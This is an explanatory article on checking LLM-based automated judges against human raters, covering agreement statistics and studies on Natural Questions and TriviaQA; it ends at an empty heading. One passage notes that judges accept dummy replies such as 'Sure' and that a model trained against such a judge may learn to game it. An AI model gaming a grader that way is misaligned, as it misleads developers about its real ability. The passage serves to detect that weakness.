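# Validating automated judges of open-ended answers against human raters

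## How an automated judge is checked against people

An automated judge is a program that gives a verdict or a score on a free-form answer. The program is now usually a large language model, and most of the answers it marks come from other language models. Developers rely on its verdicts to compare two versions of a model or decide whether one is ready for release. To validate a judge, researchers collect people's verdicts on a sample of answers and measure how closely the judge's verdicts match them.

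A multiple-choice test needs no judge, because a program can check the chosen letter. But picking an option from a list is a different skill from producing an answer, and people mostly ask language models to produce answers. A correct answer can then be worded in many ways. Older test sets dealt with this by string matching, which accepts an answer if it equals or contains a reference answer stored with the question. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports that a middle initial in a name can make string matching reject a correct answer, and that exact matching marked down Cohere's models for writing dates the Canadian or British way. String matching can also accept a wrong answer. If the reference answer is "Paris", for example, "Lyon, not Paris" can pass because it contains that string. A judge that responds to meaning should avoid both mistakes, but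 whether a particular judge does has to be measured.

### Three marking tasks

Verga and colleagues give notation for the three tasks that judges perform. In reference comparison, the judge receives a candidate answer *a* and a reference answer *r*, and returns a verdict J(*a*, *r*), typically "correct" or "incorrect". In single-answer scoring, it receives the answer without a reference and returns J(*a*), often a mark on a short scale. What a 4 out of 5 means depends only on the instructions and the model's training, although a rubric (a list of criteria written in advance) leaves less room for interpretation. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and returns a verdict J(*a*, *b*) that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so evaluators commonly run each pair in both orders.

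The human raters' work also depends on the task. For reference comparison, Verga and colleagues showed annotators one anonymous answer at a time, with the question and the reference, and asked only whether the answer contained the reference's meaning. This was meant to limit the influence of a preference for some model's style. Someone choosing between two essays has no reference to check them against. Ninety per cent agreement with people therefore means something different in each task, and a judge's good results on one task are weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

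### What goes into a validation set

A validation set consists of questions, candidate answers, usually reference answers, human raters with their instructions, and a pooling rule that combines several raters' verdicts into one label. Any of these can distort the result.

The choice of questions and candidate answers determines how many correct and incorrect answers the judge is tested on. When strong models answer easy questions, nearly every answer is correct, so the set hardly tests whether the judge can recognise a mistake. Suppose 1,000 answers include only 20 wrong ones and the judge rejects 10 of those. The judge's estimated rejection rate for wrong answers is then 50%, with a margin of about 22 points either way. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, drawn from several models, because a judge's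 errors may depend on which model wrote the answer. The paper explains that researchers seldom get such a set because nobody knows which answers are wrong until the raters have marked them, and discarding surplus correct answers wastes labels that cost money.

Reference answers distort agreement figures in a way that is harder to notice. If the reference list omits an acceptable answer, a judge and raters who all follow the list will reject that answer, and this counts as agreement. Agreement can therefore be nearly perfect while the judge and raters both mark correct answers as wrong. Only raters who are free to overrule the reference can reveal the problem.

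The choice of raters matters because those who lack the knowledge to check an answer may reward fluent prose. A judge with the same bias will then agree with them whether or not the answer is correct.

The judge and the human raters should be instructed to answer the same question. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) built their judges' prompts from the guidelines they gave to people. A prompt's wording can greatly affect how well the judge agrees with the raters. In 2024 Verga and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with questions from one trivia-style dataset. GPT-4's kappa, an agreement coefficient defined below, was 0.52 with bare instructions and 0.73 with worked examples and a warning not to "overthink". They suspected that the model had been using background knowledge when its task was only to compare two texts. A judge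 should therefore be validated again whenever its prompt changes.

Pooling several raters' labels into one hides how much they disagreed. A majority vote among three raters gives the same label whether the vote is 3–0 or 2–1. If three raters mark an answer 1, 1 and 5, the median is 1 and the mean 2.3, and neither shows that one rater thought the answer excellent. Pairwise comparison also requires a decision about how to treat ties. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, follow the common practice of computing percent agreement only on pairs where the human label is not a tie. Agreement computed this way does not measure whether the judge can recognise two equally good answers.

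### Measuring agreement

Let a judge and a human each accept or reject *N* answers. Write *a* for the number both accept, *d* for the number both reject, *b* for those only the judge accepts and *c* for those only the human accepts. Percent agreement is

P = (a + d) / N

Its weakness is that two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither has read the answers. Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement E that the raters' overall verdict frequencies would produce on their own, and divide by the room that is left:

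coefficient = (P − E) / (1 − E)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means less than that. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi share this formula and differ only in E. If the judge accepts a share *j* of the answers and the human a share *h*, then

Cohen's kappa: E = j × h + (1 − j) × (1 − h)

Scott's pi: E = m² + (1 − m)², where m = (j + h) / 2

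Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own acceptance rate, while pi uses one shared rate for both. Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with pi between two versions of their paper. They argue that a difference in acceptance rates is part of what validation should detect, and that kappa absorbs this difference into chance agreement. The objection is sound, but the two coefficients rarely differ much, and they are equal when the acceptance rates are equal. If a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 answers and the human accepts 500, all of them among the judge's 700, percent agreement is 80%, kappa is 0.60 and pi is 0.58.

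Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the answers at random. It can handle any number of raters, including raters who skipped some items. For two raters giving accept-or-reject verdicts on a large sample, it is practically equal to Scott's pi. It also works for ordered marks, where a 4 against a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, but someone must decide how much weight each size of disagreement gets. Artstein and Poesio argue in their survey of these coefficients, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that weighted measures like alpha suit many labelling tasks better than kappa does, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

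Sensitivity and specificity treat the human label as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, a / (a + c). Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, d / (b + d). Each is calculated from only one class of answers, so adding more correct answers of the same difficulty changes neither.

### One agreement figure, two judges

Judge A and a human mark the same 1,000 answers, and the human accepts 900. Both accept 850 and both reject 50. They disagree on the other 100, with each accepting 50 that the other rejects. Judge B and the human mark another 1,000 answers, of which the human accepts 500. Both accept 450, both reject 450, and they disagree on the other 100 in the same way. The last column of the table shows judge B's results if it kept the same sensitivity and specificity on a set like judge A's, where the human accepts 90% of answers.

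| | Judge A, 90% of answers correct | Judge B, 50% correct | Judge B, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 850 | 450 | 810 |
| Both reject | 50 | 450 | 90 |
| Only the judge accepts | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Only the human accepts | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (kappa's E) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 90% | 90% |
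| Specificity | 50% | 90% | 90% |

In the first column, both parties accept 90% of the answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Judge A's agreement is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, and 8/18 is 0.44. In the second column, chance agreement is 0.50, and judge B's agreement is 40 points above that out of a possible 50, or 0.80.

Judge A's low kappa reflects a real weakness, because the judge accepted half of the wrong answers. Its percent agreement was high despite this weakness because most answers in the set were correct. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and the same error rates, its agreement would drop to 72%, while its kappa would stay at 0.44.

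In the last column, judge B is unchanged, but its kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.59 because the mix of answers changed. Kappas from two validation sets are therefore not comparable unless the reader knows the label frequencies in both.

Verbal scales do little to help interpret agreement scores. On the Landis and Koch scale, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces, 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, and Verga and colleagues begin "moderate" at 0.6, roughly where Landis and Koch begin "substantial".

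### Is kappa too harsh?

Kappa's dependence on label frequencies is an old complaint in medicine. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives the example of two rheumatologists who agree on whether a disease has progressed in 38 of 46 radiographs. Kappa is 0.63 when they see progression in 37% of the images, but lower when they see it in 80%, even though they still agree on 38. Kappa can be low when a condition is rare, even if agreement is high, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes as "highly contradictory".

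Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, recommend abandoning kappa altogether. They wrote about remote sensing, where researchers check maps made from satellite images against the ground, and they mainly object to using randomness as a baseline. Applied to automated judges, the objection is that nobody proposes to mark answers at random, so how much better a judge does than random marking is of no practical interest. They replace kappa with two measures that add up to total disagreement. Quantity disagreement is the difference in how often the two raters use each verdict. For accept-or-reject marking it is |b − c| / N, where b and c are the numbers of answers that only the first rater and only the second rater accepted, and N is the total number of answers. Allocation disagreement is the remainder, the disagreements that cancel out in those totals. Foody (2020), in *Explaining the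 unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, again argued against using kappa for maps.

Splitting disagreement into quantity and allocation is informative, but it does not distinguish the two judges in the worked example. Judge A on its set and judge B on the balanced set both have zero quantity disagreement and ten points of allocation disagreement, even though A accepts half of all wrong answers and B accepts a tenth. Adoption has also been partial. *A Call to Interpret Disagreement Components during Classification Assessment* reviewed 200 articles that cite *Death to Kappa* and found that a quarter followed both of that paper's recommendations and a quarter followed neither.

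Thakur and colleagues also cite a second critique, *The Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC) is More Informative Than Cohen's Kappa* (Chicco, Warrens and Jurman, 2021). It objects to kappa's behaviour below zero, where a classifier that gets every item wrong can have a kappa anywhere from −1 to 0. Few validated judges have a kappa that low. Chicco and colleagues do not argue that kappa is too harsh, and they call low values alongside high agreement "welcomed", since a classifier that produces them is far from perfect. The Matthews coefficient is a correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts, and it equals kappa exactly when the two kinds of error are equally frequent. It is therefore also 0.44 for judge A and 0.80 for judge B on the balanced set.

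Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses a different chance term and is less sensitive to skewed labels. In the worked example, judge A has an AC1 of 0.88 and judge B has 0.80 on the balanced set, so the worse judge ranks higher. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, warn that AC1 and kappa compare observed agreement with conceptually different things.

Collot and colleagues raise the objection most relevant to automated judges. They argue that kappa, pi and alpha measure consistency between two labellers, while a judge's user wants accuracy against the truth, and that correcting for chance has no purpose where the truth is known. They recommend Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) or balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), which carry the same information. Judge A has a J of 0.44, and Judge B has a J of 0.80 on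 both sets.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that when the classes are reweighted to equal size, kappa becomes a rescaled average of the per-class hit rates, which with two classes is J. The two camps therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. "Too harsh" is a fair description of judge B's 0.59 if the reader wants to know about the judge rather than its performance on one particular mix of classes, but it is no defence of judge A.

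The argument for J assumes that the human label is the truth, which is harmless when the question is what the capital of France is. When the question is which of two poems is better, the label is another reader's opinion, so a measure of consistency between readers describes the situation more accurately. In either case, readers can compute whichever coefficient they trust if the paper reports the four counts. Many evaluators report much less. Norman and colleagues found in 2026 that the established judge benchmarks still use raw agreement as their primary measure.

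### Verdicts, averages and rankings

How good a judge has to be depends on what its user needs. A teacher who returns marked answers to students needs the right verdict on each answer, and should look at sensitivity and specificity. A developer may only need the right average score for a model. Someone choosing between models needs them ranked correctly, which is possible even if every score is ten points too low.

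A judge's average score can match the human's even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Judge A and the human each accept 900 answers, but the totals match only because Judge A's 50 wrong acceptances cancel its 50 wrong rejections. Judge B, on a set with the same 900 correct answers, accepts only 820. Judge A therefore looks better by average score alone, even though it cannot recognise a mistake.

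The cancellation is luck, and it fails for the next model. Collot and colleagues give the general rule. If a share *x* of a model's answers is correct, the judge will report

measured share = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

When a model answers 80% of questions correctly, judge A reports 85.6% and judge B reports 74%. The true gap between this model and the one at 90% is 10 points, but judge A reports a gap of 4.4 points and judge B a gap of 8. In general, a judge multiplies true differences by J. A low J keeps the models in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them, so the user needs more questions to tell a real difference from noise.

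Percent agreement gives little information about a model's average score beyond a limit on its error. That error cannot exceed the share of answers on which judge and human disagree, so 90% agreement guarantees only that the score is within 10 points of the human one. In the trivia experiment of Thakur and colleagues, even the judges that agreed most with people gave scores up to 5 points off, while a crude check for whether the response contained a reference answer, with a Scott's pi of only 0.64, ranked nine models almost exactly as people did.

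All of this holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a judge marks a model with 80% correct answers as leniently as judge A, and a model with 90% as strictly as judge B. The first model then gets 85.6% and the second gets 82%, so the worse model ranks higher. Something similar happened when Verga and colleagues had GPT-4 rank models in 2024. It ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the votes of human users had ranked that version fourth.

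Testing whether a judge ranks models correctly requires human verdicts on several models, with the judge's errors broken down by model. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. But each simulated judge had the same error rates for every model, so the result does not apply to judges that favour some models. The study did not compare kappa with these measures.

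### Agreement among the raters

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. If each question has a definite right verdict, and two raters each find it 90% of the time with independent errors, they agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A flawless judge would agree with either rater on only 90%, because it differs from the rater whenever the rater is wrong. A judge as good as the raters would reach 82%, which looks mediocre unless the reader knows that the raters agree with each other at the same rate.

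Pooling several raters' votes into one label changes these agreement rates. The majority vote of three such raters is right about 97% of the time, and a judge exactly as good as one person agrees with it on 88% of the answers. Two people agree with each other on only 82%, so comparing the two figures makes the judge look better than a human when it is only as good. A fair comparison scores a held-out human, a rater whose vote is not part of the pooled label, against that same label. A rater whose vote is included agrees with the majority 91% of the time, three points more than an equally good rater whose vote is left out.

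Thakur and colleagues first measured how well human raters agreed with each other, then tested the automated judges. Three people marked 1,200 answers and agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time, so the researchers could attribute nearly all further disagreement to the judges. They chose trivia questions for that reason. They note that human agreement is often low on the tasks where automated judges are more often used, such as comparing two long answers, which makes the judges hard to evaluate.

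Competent raters can also disagree because a question has more than one good answer, or because they value different things in an answer. Pooling their ratings does not remove this kind of disagreement. The arithmetic above treats every disagreement as someone's mistake, and a majority vote helps because mistakes tend to cancel. When neither rater is mistaken, the majority label records which preference was more common among the people hired, and the judge is marked wrong each time it agrees with the minority.

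## Short factual answers from Natural Questions and TriviaQA

When a question has one short factual answer, a disagreement between an automated judge and a human rater usually means one of them made a mistake. Research on such questions mainly uses two public datasets. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, with short reference answers from Wikipedia. TriviaQA has about 95,000 questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, each with a list of accepted wordings. For one cricket question, the list includes "Sunil Manohar Gavaskar", "SM Gavaskar" and "Gavaskar".

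### Where string matching fails

For years researchers marked both collections by string matching. The usual rule, exact match, accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer once a program has removed capital letters, punctuation and articles. A softer rule, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words. If *p* is the share of the candidate answer's words that also occur in the reference, and *r* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate, then

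F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

and the answer gets the highest F1 it reaches against any reference.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples where both rules go wrong, taken from SQuAD, a set of questions about given Wikipedia passages. One question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain", so *p* is 1, *r* is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67, even though the candidate omits "infrequent", the word that made the reference true. "P is not equal to NP" gets an F1 of 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim about computational complexity. "0.5–1.4 m" gets 0 against "50–140 cm", although the two ranges are the same. Whether two answers match sometimes depends on the question. For example, "secondary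 school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" only if the question asked which teachers.

To find out how often exact match rejects a good answer, Bulian and colleagues showed raters a question, its passage, the reference and a candidate that had failed exact match. Raters judged whether the candidate would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. This test is deliberately asymmetric, since a candidate can improve on the reference but fails if it drops relevant detail. Raters accepted 55% of the pairs and agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84). The 55% can't be used directly to correct a model's score, because it counts pairs of texts, and in part of the data the same candidate appears against several references. Token F1 also proved a poor graded score, because among pairs that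 shared any words, the mix of equivalent and non-equivalent answers was similar at low and high F1.

These raters compared two texts without checking facts. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) took on the harder task of judging whether an answer was true. They used 301 questions from Natural Questions and 1,490 distinct answers from twelve systems. Two of the researchers marked each answer using a search engine, without knowing which answers were references, and a third person settled their 202 disagreements.

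InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. It had answered in full sentences, which can never exactly match a two-word reference answer. When the prompt included 64 worked examples, it scored 33.9% by exact match, ranking eleventh of the twelve systems, and 75.8% by human judgment, ranking first.

Of the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected, half (50.3%) gave the reference's meaning in other words. Another 15.0% were more or less detailed than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". List-style questions, which have more good answers than the reference list contains, accounted for 20.6%. The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions and wrong references, such as one that names the K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico. A judge that recognizes paraphrases can accept the first group, but it would have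 to overrule the reference to accept the last.

### Five systems and 24,790 answers

In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built a validation set called EVOUNA to test judges on this kind of answer. In the spring of 2023, they asked five systems 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. One was DPR+FiD, an older design that retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages and generates a very short answer from them. Three were OpenAI models, which the paper calls GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, and the last was Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot with web search.

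The researchers marked the answers themselves. They first removed questions whose answers change over time and reference answers too malformed to use, such as a lone opening bracket. One person then marked the answers of DPR+FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5, a second marked ChatGPT-4's and a third marked Bing Chat's. They measured agreement between two annotators on 500 answers from each system on each collection. Cohen's kappa was between 0.86 and 0.92 on Natural Questions and between 0.97 and 1.00 on TriviaQA.

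The table shows the results on Natural Questions. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. String matching requires DPR+FiD's answer to match a reference answer exactly, while answers from the four more verbose systems only need to contain one. The judge in the last two columns is GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003).

| Answering system | Average length | Correct, by people | Correct, by string matching | Correct, by GPT-3.5 judge | Judge's agreement with people |
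|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 4.8 | 68.9% | 59.2% | 67.3% | 93.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 65.5% | 50.7% | 58.8% | 84.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 73.0% | 57.9% | 63.0% | 82.2% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 39.9 | 78.8% | 61.8% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 79.9% | 65.4% | 54.1% | 69.5% |

String matching marked every system down, by 10 to 17 points. Its errors were nearly all of one kind: across the Natural Questions answers, it wrongly rejected 14.7% and wrongly accepted 1.1%. Because the errors were so uniform, the order of the systems mostly survived. On Natural Questions only DPR+FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 changed places, and on TriviaQA the order was the same as the human one. Wang and colleagues are harder on string matching than this. They conclude that no automatic method reproduced the human ranking, but their paper prints two conflicting sets of human scores, and on TriviaQA string matching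 gives the right order by either set. (The scores in the table above are the ones that fit the paper's precision and recall figures.)

The GPT-3.5 judge agreed with people on 93.6% of DPR+FiD's terse answers but only 69.5% of Bing Chat's answers to the same questions, where the crude containment check agreed 82.3% of the time. Almost all of the drop was in sensitivity, which fell from 94% to 65%, meaning the judge rejected about a third of Bing Chat's correct answers. Specificity, calculated from the same published figures, stayed between 85% and 92% for all five systems. The judge ranked Bing Chat last, although people had ranked it first. Its error rates differed from one model to the next, which is the danger described in the previous section.

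### Was it the length?

Wang and colleagues point to answer length as a source of the judge's errors. The judge was right on 90% of answers with up to 35 tokens, 71% of those with 36 to 70, and 40% of those above 175.

Length cannot be the only cause, though. ChatGPT-3.5's answers averaged only eight tokens shorter than Bing Chat's, yet the judge did 13 points better on them. The researchers suspect that Bing Chat's formatting and extra information also made its answers harder to judge. A separate human marker graded Bing Chat's answers, which might have made them look harder to judge than they were. But a second annotator agreed with that marker on 95.5% of the 500 answers they both marked, so the choice of marker can explain only a small part of a 24-point drop.

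The judge's agreement with human raters depended heavily on the prompt. Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict raised agreement from 69.5% to 80.4% on Bing Chat's answers but lowered it from 93.6% to 90.2% on DPR+FiD's. Asking for the verdict first and a reason afterwards lowered agreement on Bing Chat's answers to 55.6%. Agreement also fell slightly when the judge was told to ignore background information, an instruction that might be expected to help with long answers. Even with the best of these prompts, the judge agreed with human raters on Bing Chat's answers less often than the containment check did.

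Kamalloo and colleagues had used the same model as a judge, but there it erred in the opposite direction. It marked 77.1% of its own full-sentence answers correct, while people marked 71.4% correct. The answers people rejected included 47 with claims that the annotators could not trace to any source. The judge accepted 30 of these, while GPT-4 accepted 9. In EVOUNA, the same judge marked 58.8% of its own answers correct, while people marked 65.5% correct. The two studies used different samples of Natural Questions, but the difference between their prompts was probably more important. One study ended its prompt with "Is candidate correct?", while the other asked whether the answer was correct according to the question and the references. These results suggest that a judge's leniency depends on both the model and the prompt.

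### What the EVOUNA annotators agreed on

High kappas in EVOUNA mean that two people applied the same marking rules in the same way. One question asks where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, S. E. Hinton's novel about rival teenage gangs, and the reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". ChatGPT-3.5 answered that they live on the East Side of town, and the annotator marked this incorrect, although it is true in the novel and is what many readers would reply.

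Bing Chat answered that the novel takes place in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and that the greasers live on the poorer East Side. Annotators marked this incorrect too, presumably because their rules told them to judge only the direct answer and disregard any surrounding explanation. A containment check would have accepted it because it contains the reference string. A judge that accepted either answer would lose a point for agreement, though that penalty seems hard to justify.

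The rules also required annotators to keep references with factual errors and to mark answers against them. For the question whether *Star Wars* was first a book or a film, the reference is "film", which the paper lists as a mistake because the novelisation came out some months before the film. A model that answers "book" is therefore wrong by EVOUNA's standard, and a judge that marks it correct gets no credit. This standard makes sense if the judge's job is to compare an answer with a reference, since its own knowledge is then a distraction. Wang and colleagues found that the GPT-3.5 judge accepted the wrong first chief minister of West Bengal even though it had been given the right name, and they suspect that the model relied on its own knowledge. Agreement with EVOUNA's labels therefore measures how well a judge follows references, whether or not the references are correct.

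### Thirteen judges on 400 trivia questions

Thakur and colleagues ran the largest comparison of judges on this kind of question, published in 2024 and revised in 2025. Nine models answered the same 400 TriviaQA questions, giving 3,600 answers. Eight were small and mid-sized open-weight models, all versions of Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, and the ninth was GPT-4 Turbo. Of the thirteen judges, eleven were language models and two were string-matching rules, exact match and containment.

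Meta's Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B agreed best with the human verdicts, each with a Scott's pi of 0.88, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at 0.87. The other judges scored well below these three, including Mistral 7B at 0.66, containment at 0.64 and exact match at 0.47. The judges differed much less in percent agreement. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with people on more than 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

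The paper concludes that the best judges, at 0.88, are still well short of people, at 0.96. This comparison has the flaw described in the previous section. The researchers scored each human rater against a majority vote that included the rater's own verdict, but compared each judge with a single person. With three raters and two possible verdicts, every split vote has one dissenter, who disagrees with both other raters. Two raters therefore disagree with each other twice as often as one rater disagrees with the majority. The human disagreement rate rises from 1.5% to 3%, and pi falls from 0.96 to about 0.92. The best judges were therefore about 0.04 below a person, half the published gap. This estimate is approximate because the three raters marked answers from Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 70B, and the second was not among the nine answering models.

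The paper's full results also include scoring errors larger than the 5-point maximum it reports for the best judges. People accepted 56.5% of the answers from the chat version of Llama-2 13B, while Llama-3 70B accepted 64.0% and Llama-3.1 70B 64.75%, both about 8 points too many. GPT-4 Turbo was never off by more than about 4 points.

As mentioned earlier, containment ranked the models almost perfectly, swapping only two adjacent models near the bottom, even though its scores were 10 to 21 points too low. Some of this was luck, because the human verdicts put three of the models within one percentage point of each other, or four answers out of 400. Containment also shrank GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Llama-2 70B from nearly 8 points by the human verdicts to 2, and a 2-point lead could easily vanish on a fresh set of 400 questions. Still, together with EVOUNA's TriviaQA results, this makes a decent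 case for using plain containment when the only question is which model knows more trivia and the reference lists include many alternative wordings.

### Half-right answers

Thakur and colleagues sorted 900 answers from Llama-2 7B by type of error and checked which errors the two leading judges caught. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B rejected 98% and 97%, respectively, of the answers that named the wrong person or thing. They rejected only 34% and 23% of under-specified answers, such as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" in response to a question about the five Tudor monarchs. Under their guidelines, the human raters had to mark such answers incorrect, just as they had to mark "December" incorrect if the reference was "December 20".

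Many teachers would give full marks for that list of monarchs. Kamalloo and colleagues were similarly lenient, counting "1960" as correct where the reference answer was "July 4, 1960". The raters within each study agreed well with one another, even though the two studies followed opposite conventions. The apparent defect in GPT-4 Turbo is therefore partly a disagreement about marking policy.

It is also unclear whether the judges were given the policy. The paper describes its judge prompts as built from the human guidelines, but the template it prints for the main evaluation asks only whether the response is correct given the references. A longer prompt, tested separately, includes the rule about under-specified answers. The three leading judges improved only slightly with more detailed instructions, and the weaker ones got worse. This suggests the judges' grading tendencies are hard to correct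 with instructions, although the published results do not show how the longer prompt affected under-specified answers in particular.

### Answers that no real model would give

The researchers also tested the judges on dummy answers. In one test, the answer was a reference answer copied word for word, so the judges should always have marked it correct. In three others, the answer was always "Yes", always "Sure", or a repetition of the question, all of which are wrong.

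Most judges correctly rejected answers that only repeated the question, but they were more likely to accept "Yes" and "Sure". Llama-2 70B accepted a significant number of these, even though its pi on real answers was a respectable 0.69. Thakur and colleagues guess that a judge given an irrelevant reply may mistakenly assess one of the references instead, though they did not test this. Some judges also rejected answers identical to a reference.

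An ordinary validation set would not reveal that a judge accepts dummy answers such as "Sure", because it contains only real attempts at the questions. This weakness matters once someone has a reason to exploit it. If developers train a model to score well with such a judge, the model may well learn to say "Sure". A batch of dummy answers can test for the weakness with little effort and no human raters, since the right verdicts are known in advance.

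### A model of leniency

When a judge is unsure, does it lean towards "correct"? To answer this, Thakur and colleagues propose a simple model with two parameters. With probability P_c the judge applies the marking criteria and reaches the right verdict. Otherwise it ignores the answer and flips a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability P_+. A correct answer can then be accepted in two ways, by proper marking or by a lucky flip, and an incorrect answer can be rejected in two ways:

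sensitivity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

specificity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+)

Adding the two equations and subtracting 1 leaves P_c on its own:

P_c = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This is Youden's J from the previous section under another name. The coin's bias follows from the first two equations:

P_+ = (1 − specificity) / (1 − P_c)

A P_+ above 0.5 means that the judge accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejects right ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the researchers estimate a P_c of 0.87 and a P_+ of 0.69, which give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 91%. For Llama-2 70B the values are 0.66 and 0.99, so it accepted practically every correct answer and a third of the incorrect ones. Nearly all the judges in the paper have a P_+ well above 0.5, except JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for judging, at 0.19. The 0.19 is probably a misprint, because a judge that strict would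 have given an average score of about 54%, and JudgeLM's average was 74.5%, above the human average of 69.75%.

Put into the previous section's formula for a judge's measured share, the two parameters give the error in a model's score when a share *s* of its answers is correct:

error = (1 − P_c) × (P_+ − s)

A lenient judge should therefore inflate the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. Llama-2 70B did so, adding 18 points to the score of the chat version of Llama-2 13B and 5 points to GPT-4 Turbo's, compared with the 14 and 3 that the formula predicts. The formula fails when GPT-4 Turbo judges the chat version of Mistral 7B. It predicts a score about one point too high, but the actual score was 4 points too low.

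Such failures are unsurprising, because nobody has shown that judges guess at random. Two parameters can reproduce any pair of error rates from a judge that does better than chance, so the fit alone is no evidence of guessing. The paper offers the 0.98 correlation between P_c and Scott's pi as validation, but that isn't evidence of guessing either, since both are calculated from the same four counts. The results on under-specified answers are evidence against random guessing. A judge that catches 98% of wrong names but 34% of vague answers is applying a looser standard to vague answers, and it will be lenient to models that produce many of them.

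### The case for questions on which people agree

Thakur and colleagues chose TriviaQA so that they could attribute nearly all disagreement to the judges. When a judge disagrees with a person about two essays, its verdict may be defensible. When they disagree about a trivia answer, the judge is nearly always wrong, so researchers can count its errors, sort them by type and trace their causes. Much of what the paper found, including the judges' leniency and their failure to catch under-specified answers, would have been hard to establish on a task where human raters disagreed about the labels.

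The second step of the argument is that a judge that fails on trivia deserves caution on harder tasks. The authors compare it to a person who cannot multiply and so is unlikely to solve differential equations. This comparison assumes that marking tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty. Matching an answer to a reference and choosing the better of two essays may be different skills, and a judge could be poor at the first and adequate at the second. The authors grant that little is known about which abilities of language models carry over to other tasks. The argument is still reasonable as a warning, but it does not support the opposite inference, that a judge that passes on trivia can be trusted with essays. A reader who sees only the figure of 0.88 may easily make that inference.

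Human agreement also depends partly on how researchers build these sets. Raters in EVOUNA marked answers against a reference, and their kappas on Natural Questions were 0.86 or higher. The annotators of Kamalloo and colleagues, who had to decide for themselves whether an answer was true, reached only 0.73 on questions from the same collection. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that changes over time. The EVOUNA researchers had removed questions with changing answers before agreement was measured. When Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their exercise on CuratedTREC, an older collection whose editors had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions, kappa rose to 0.84. The comparison between the studies is loose, since the answers and the coefficients differ, but the results fit the expectation that agreement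 rises when raters have a reference and when contested questions are removed.

A judge given a reference answer doesn't have to determine independently whether an answer is true, and when ambiguous questions are removed, it seldom has to recognise a correct answer that the reference omits. It may have to do both in later use. Because the raters agree on nearly everything, the data also cannot show whether a judge would agree with the majority, a minority or nobody when raters reasonably disagree.

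The answers in the trivia experiment were also short, because the chat models were instructed to reply in a few words. The judges therefore did not face the kind of answer on which GPT-3.5 had failed in EVOUNA. They also rarely had to judge an answer that gives the right name and then adds a false detail. Such an answer is correct under EVOUNA's rules, which count only the direct answer, but incorrect under the guidelines of Thakur and colleagues. This difference affects more verdicts as answers get longer.

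### Short-answer judging in 2026

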